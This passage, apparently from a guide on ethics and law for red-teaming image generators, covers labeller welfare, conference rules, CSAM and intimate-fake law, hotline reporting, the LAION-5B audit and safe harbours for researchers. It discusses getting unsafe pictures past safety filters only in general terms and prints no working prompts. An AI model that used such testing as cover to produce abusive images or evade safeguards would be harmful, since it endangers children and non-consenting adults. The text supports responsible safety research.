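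Hannah Rose Kirk later worked on a public contest to find failures in image generators, described in *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024). Participants looked for harmless-sounding prompts that produced unsafe pictures. In the first round, 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 submitted something. The organisers encouraged participants to set their own limits on what they investigated, and gave them support resources and the team's email address.

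Contests on the same platform normally have participants check one another's submissions. Quaye and colleagues thought it would be unethical to require people to look at harmful pictures that others had found. They instead hired 14 professional raters with safety training and access to specialised support, and five of them checked each submission. If the raters shared roughly 1,500 submissions equally, each judged about 540. To check the raters' work, the team mixed in examples with known answers, and the raters got 92% of the image questions right. However, the raters were probably less diverse than the participants, which matters when judging stereotypes or hate symbols.

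The volunteers had less protection than the raters. Each prompt returned up to 12 pictures, so someone who tried 50 prompts could see 600. The organisers also held six college hackathons, some online and some in person, where many participants were presumably under 25. Das and colleagues cite evidence that people under 25 may be more vulnerable to stress from this kind of work, although the evidence is mostly about brain development in general.

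Consent is harder to judge when the labellers are colleagues. Kharlapenko and colleagues told their labellers what the pictures might contain and let them skip any they didn't want to see. But a junior researcher may find it awkward to skip pictures that a supervisor needs labelled. Someone outside the project could collect the refusals, so that the supervisor never learns who refused what. The team should record skipped pictures separately, because counting them as harmless would lower the success rate, perhaps by leaving out the worst cases.

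Before they agree, labellers should know the categories of pictures, roughly how many there are and whether any show real people. They should be able to accept one category and refuse another. Paid workers must also be able to stop without losing money. Das and colleagues paid $1.71 for a task of about 14 minutes, a rate of $7.25 an hour. Somebody who earns so little per task has a strong reason to finish it even when distressed.

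There is no well-supported limit on how many pictures a person can safely see in a day. In the Instagram experiment, people who uncovered more pictures became more anxious, but the correlation was only 0.14. A team has to set a cautious limit, ask labellers how they are doing and lower the limit if necessary. Some people react days later, so the team should keep offering counselling after the job ends.

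### What conferences and arXiv require

The requirements below are from the 2025 submission rounds. Conferences revise their rules every year, so researchers need to check the current call for papers.

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejects papers submitted without its checklist. One question covers safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and lists image generators as an example. Others cover crowdworkers' instructions and pay, risks to participants, and ethics approval. Researchers may answer no to a question if they give a reason.

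ACL, the leading conference on language processing, has a similar compulsory checklist. Researchers use it to report whether they looked for offensive content and identifiable people in their data, what they told annotators about risks, how much they paid them and how they obtained consent.

CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, encourages researchers to discuss possible harm to society and expects them to get ethics approval where the rules on human subjects require it.

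USENIX Security requires every paper to discuss ethics and, in its guidelines, asks researchers to consider their team's wellbeing. It also expects them to share the materials behind their results or explain why they can't. Researchers with a set of prohibited pictures could reasonably meet both demands by keeping the pictures in a restricted archive and briefly explaining why they aren't public.

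None of these conferences prescribes a way to mask figures, so researchers and reviewers decide. arXiv has no ethics checklist. Its moderators mainly check that a submission is scholarly and belongs in the chosen subject. Researchers can replace a paper, but earlier versions normally stay public, so they need to check every figure before the first upload.

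## What the law lets researchers test, keep and publish

Making or possessing CSAM is illegal in most countries, even for research, and more countries now punish people who make or share fake sexual images of real adults. For most other images, researchers' main legal risk comes from the company whose filter they are testing.

### Testing for CSAM in the United States

US federal law prohibits producing, distributing and possessing CSAM, with no general exception for research. The definition includes a computer-made picture that looks just like a photograph of a child in sexually explicit conduct, and a picture altered to show an identifiable child in such conduct. A separate obscenity law covers some images of children who don't exist. A tester who checks whether a filter blocks such pictures may therefore commit a crime if the filter fails and the generator produces one. Attempts are also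 crimes, so the tester may still be liable if the generator refuses.

Someone charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly, in good faith, destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. The defence doesn't cover making or distributing images.

The limit of three matters for automated tests of ordinary nudity filters because a large study could reach it by accident, possibly before anyone had looked at the pictures. If one in 10,000 pictures from adult sexual prompts happened to look like a child (an invented rate), a study as large as Xie and colleagues', with 36,000 pictures, would have a 97% chance of producing at least one such image and about a 70% chance of producing three or more.

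The law is less settled for AI images of children who don't exist. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene images of this kind but allowed a charge of producing such images to proceed. The government appealed, and a researcher would be unwise to plan a study around the ruling.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued for several years that the law deters the wrong people. Pfefferkorn pointed out in an early paper on computer-generated CSAM that abusers can already make explicit pictures on home computers. Meanwhile, a company's own staff may be afraid to check what its product can do. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes Stanford research recommending that Congress let companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution.

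She returned to the subject in January 2026, after the Grok scandal. In a newspaper article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she wrote that current laws don't "correctly distinguish" well-meaning testers from malicious users. She asked Congress for immediate hearings. According to Newser, she cited as precedent the Justice Department's 2022 decision to protect good-faith security researchers, which came only after major Russian hacks. Because that decision was a policy for federal prosecutors, a similar policy on CSAM would leave testers exposed to state prosecutors, which is a good reason to ask for a statute instead.

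Two related bills in Congress don't cover people who test what a generator can produce. The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, sponsored by Senators Cornyn and Kim, concerns CSAM in training data. According to congress.wiki, it would set up a voluntary framework and give some protection from liability. The *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, summarised by BillTrack50 (2025), would protect approved cloud companies that store abuse images for the police. It went from the Senate to the House in May 2026.

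### The British testing defence

The UK has gone further, with ministers announcing a defence for authorised testers in November 2025. Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM is already a crime there, according to the UK government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act (2026). Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The Internet Watch Foundation (2025), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them taken down, welcomed the plan because testers risked committing an offence even by creating an image inadvertently.

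Since 29 June 2026, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has let the Secretary of State make regulations to create the defence. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, and the minister must then authorise each tester. No regulations appear to have been made so far, so the defence probably protects nobody yet.

The minister will also decide who qualifies. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) adds civil servants. The Act doesn't exclude universities or security firms, but it gives them no right to be authorised. Parliament will have no vote on individual testers, because the government considers choosing them "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". A developer with a government contract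 may get authorisation more easily than an academic who criticises developers.

The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, let the minister suspend or withdraw it, impose fees, and make breaching the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The government has promised that a group of AI and child-safety experts will help design safeguards to prevent leaks and protect testers' wellbeing. The Act does not cover publication. If the conditions stopped authorised testers from reporting even a failure rate, the public would learn no more than it does from a company's confidential bounty.

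The defence could eventually cover more than CSAM. The Act's list of relevant offences includes possessing extreme pornography, creating, requesting or sharing intimate images of adults without consent, and possessing what British law calls a paedophile manual. Section 75 of the Act, which was not in force in the summer of 2026, will extend the manual offence to advice on creating abuse images with AI. A paper with a working method for getting CSAM out of a generator could then be illegal to possess in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without a legitimate reason, so researchers would have a legal as well as an ethical reason to withhold the method.

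### Reporting a suspected abuse image without keeping it

A researcher without legal authority shouldn't test for CSAM. But tests of ordinary nudity filters can produce a picture that might show a child, so the research team should agree beforehand on what to do if that happens.

The researcher should stop the whole run at the first sign of such a picture. Trying the prompt again to confirm the failure would mean knowingly attempting to make another illegal image. The researcher shouldn't download or screenshot the picture, or send it to a colleague for a second opinion. A written note of the product, the account, the time and any request number is enough for the company to find the prompt and picture in its logs.

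The researcher then reports the suspected failure to the company and to the national hotline, which is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) CyberTipline in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK. If software has already saved a copy, the researcher needs a lawyer the same day, because keeping the file may count as possession and deleting it without a record may look like concealment.

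Reporting promptly also helps because the company may report the tester. US law requires platforms to report apparent CSAM once they become aware of it, as Pfefferkorn explains on the technology site Techdirt, and the platform may know only the user's account name. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom has finalised rules that would require platforms hosting user-shared content to permanently ban adults who share CSAM. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that there may be an exception for people who promptly report unwanted images. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

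In 2025 Google suspended the account of Mark Russo, a developer building software to detect nudity, after he unknowingly uploaded abuse images to his Google storage. The images were in NudeNet, a public dataset that many researchers had used. 404 Media reported that Google restored the account after one of the site's reporters asked about the case. Image-safety researchers routinely download such datasets, so before copying one, they should ask whether anyone has screened it for abuse images.

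Stopping early leaves the researcher with a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate. If the first suspect picture appears on the 4,000th try, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 1,100 to one in 160,000. The result is still worth publishing in a sentence that gives the number of tries, the product and the date of the report to the hotline. The company can follow up more safely by sending the same request to its prompt filter with the image model switched off, which avoids generating another picture.

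### How Stanford reported abuse images in LAION-5B

A 2023 study at the Stanford Internet Observatory showed that researchers can document illegal images without publishing or even viewing them. David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, investigated LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web links to pictures, with captions, used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. Anyone training a model on the dataset has to download the pictures from those links.

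Thiel used the dataset's safety scores to select links likely to lead to explicit pictures. He then checked those pictures with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. This let him identify illegal pictures without looking at them. He also used a classifier and searched for pictures similar to the known ones. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to handle such material, checked some of the results.

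The study found 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside checks confirmed 1,008. Thiel published the counts and described the method but did not publish the links, which went to NCMEC and the Canadian centre so that they could get the images removed. LAION withdrew the dataset around the time of publication. In August 2024, after checking the links against lists from child-protection organisations, it released a version with 2,236 of them removed.

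Readers could trust the number because an independent body with legal access had confirmed part of it. The study also had a practical result without anyone outside the hotlines needing to see a link. But it could not recall the copies of LAION-5B that people had already downloaded, and someone with an old copy and Thiel's description could have looked for the same links. Publishing the method created that risk, but without the warning, people would have gone on downloading abuse images unknowingly.

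The technique works much less well for image generators, because PhotoDNA recognises pictures that somebody has already identified and a newly generated picture isn't on any list. A classifier or a person has to judge the new image, which again raises the legal problem of possessing it. The same division of labour still applies, with the researcher finding the pattern and an organisation with legal authority confirming what the pictures show.

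### Tests that use real people's photographs

For images of adults, legality depends mostly on consent. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a convincing AI fake. If the image is a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The Act exempts some good-faith disclosures, including those made for a legitimate scientific purpose or to report unlawful content. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

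The Take It Down Act doesn't prohibit making an intimate fake, so a researcher who creates one in a test and never shares it probably doesn't break that law, though state laws can be stricter. In England, the same test could be a crime even if nothing is shared, because creating or requesting an intimate fake of an adult without consent has been an offence since 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. A researcher might be able to raise a defence, but Parliament put both offences on the list for the future testing defence, which suggests that testers shouldn't rely on existing defences.

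Another new UK offence bears directly on what researchers release. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act, in force since 29 June 2026, prohibits making or supplying a "thing" for use in creating intimate fakes, with a maximum sentence of three years. Its main target is nudification apps, but a "thing" includes a program and "information in electronic form". The offence depends on whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the thing was made or supplied for that use.

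A paper reporting that a filter missed 5% of nude fakes should be safe under that test. A public folder containing a working prompt and a script for uploading photographs is harder to distinguish from a nudification tool. The researcher could argue that the release helps prevent crime, or could try to prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. Vetting everyone who gets the code would support the second argument, which a public download would undermine. The testing defence doesn't currently cover this offence, so it wouldn't protect even an authorised tester who released such code.

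The EU leaves more to national law for now. Its 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making a sexual fake of someone and then publishing it without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states have until June 2027 to comply, and some already have stricter laws. European data-protection law also applies to recognisable photographs, so a researcher needs a lawful reason to collect and process one even if the final picture stays on an encrypted disk. In 2026 EU lawmakers also moved to ban AI systems that produce such fakes under the AI Act, a change aimed more at providers than at people testing the systems.

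The table gives the general position for a tester with no special authorisation. It leaves out US state law and company terms.

| Picture made in a test | US federal law | UK law | Safer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of a child | Crime to make, hold or share | Crime to make, hold or share | None by an unauthorised tester |
| Nude fake of a real adult without consent | Crime to publish in many cases, but not to make | Crime to make, request or share | Consenting adult or invented face |
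| Gore showing invented adults | Generally legal | Generally legal unless it is extreme pornography | A small number of tries |

These laws are why careful testers use consenting adults or synthetic faces. Consent has to cover the sexual alteration of the photograph, which companies will receive it, who will look at the result, and when the team will delete it. A junior colleague or student may feel pressured to agree. The team should let participants withdraw, although it can't make a company erase every log.

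Using a synthetic face avoids pressuring anyone to consent, but the face must look clearly adult, and the team should run a reverse image search in case it closely resembles a real person. A product may also treat an AI-made face differently from a photograph, so ten successes with synthetic faces wouldn't prove that the product would undress a real person. The team could reasonably check this by also testing with photographs of one or two consenting adults.

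### Terms of service, hacking law and copyright

A researcher who makes only legal pictures can still violate an AI company's terms of service, which commonly forbid bypassing safeguards and make no exception for research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* points out that company policies don't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to national security.

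The most likely penalty is a ban. Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film artist, after he showed that its generator would produce near-copies of film scenes, and banned him again when he opened a new account. His tests were about copyright, but a nudity test would break the rules more obviously. A ban can end a study halfway through and prevent the retest that should come before publication. If the researcher used a personal account, a ban can also lock them out of their email and files.

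Criminal hacking charges are much less likely. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone allowed to open a file doesn't violate the law just by using it for a forbidden purpose. By similar reasoning, typing a prohibited prompt into one's own account probably isn't hacking. Using a stolen login is hacking, and opening new accounts after the company has explicitly revoked access is risky. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against prosecuting good-faith security research offers some further reassurance, but a prosecutor could doubt that a gory picture reveals a security flaw. The UK's Computer Misuse Act was written in 1990 without a research defence.

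Researchers probably worried more about copyright law than they needed to. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, and researchers feared that a company might call its safety filter such a lock. Tim Boucher, an independent tester, told the US Copyright Office that the uncertainty had "a real chilling effect" on work such as finding non-consensual content. In 2024 the office refused to create an exemption for this research. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the office also clarified, as a coalition of security companies had asked, that these testing techniques do not violate section 1201. An exemption would have been clearer, but companies could still have closed researchers' accounts.

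### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from these consequences. In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's disclosure rules and try to avoid harm, and not to ban them for the testing itself. Companies could keep the promise about bans by letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or by giving banned researchers an independent appeal. More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea.

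One promise protects researchers from lawsuits and the other from account bans, and neither helps much without the other. For image tests, protection from bans probably matters more, since companies ban accounts far more often than they sue researchers.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group widened the proposal. They wanted researchers to report AI flaws on a standard form, and companies to run disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs and include a safe harbour. They also proposed a central clearing house to pass reports on. One company's safe harbour doesn't bind another, so a researcher who tests an app built on another company's generator may need permission from both companies.

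Companies have adopted parts of this. After seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI broadened its safe harbour to mention research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research, although its exact scope remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, one of the largest bug bounty platforms, introduced standard safe-harbour wording for AI research, which its customers can choose whether to adopt. Those that do agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to take legal action, and to waive terms of service that conflict with the testing.

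At many companies, a researcher still can't tell whether any protection applies. Piao and colleagues treated safe harbour as a separate part of a disclosure policy because companies often set it apart from their other legal terms. They found that 115 of the 264 AI companies they studied (44%) accepted reports of flaws without mentioning AI. If one of these policies protects "security research", it's unclear whether that covers someone who gets a violent picture past a filter. A researcher can settle the question by asking for written permission before starting, though the request warns the company that a test is coming.

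Companies object that abusers would claim to be researchers. Some would, and they would outnumber the real ones. Suppose a company bans 50 researchers and 1,000 abusers, and all of them appeal, saying they were doing research. A reviewer who accepts 90% of the researchers' appeals and rejects 95% of the abusers' would restore the accounts of 45 researchers and 50 abusers. Rejecting 99% of the abusers' appeals would reduce the number of abusers restored to 10, but few companies could judge appeals that accurately from an email and a list of prompts.

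The company can distinguish researchers from abusers more reliably by using evidence that is hard to invent after a ban. A researcher can register a plan with a university or a bounty platform before the first test, stating the product, the type of picture, the maximum number of tries and the date of the report. An abuser who made 400 nude pictures of one classmate can't produce such a plan afterwards, and one who registers a plan in advance has given a name to an organisation that can check what happened. Researchers without a university would need another body willing to register them, or the safe harbour would protect only people backed by an institution.

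It is also better to remove protection when a tester exceeds the registered plan than to judge the tester's motives. A tester who registered 20 tries with synthetic faces and then uploaded a stranger's photograph loses the safe harbour's protection, whether or not the purpose was research. The company couldn't excuse that test anyway, because it can waive its own terms but has no power to permit CSAM or to consent on behalf of the person in the photograph.
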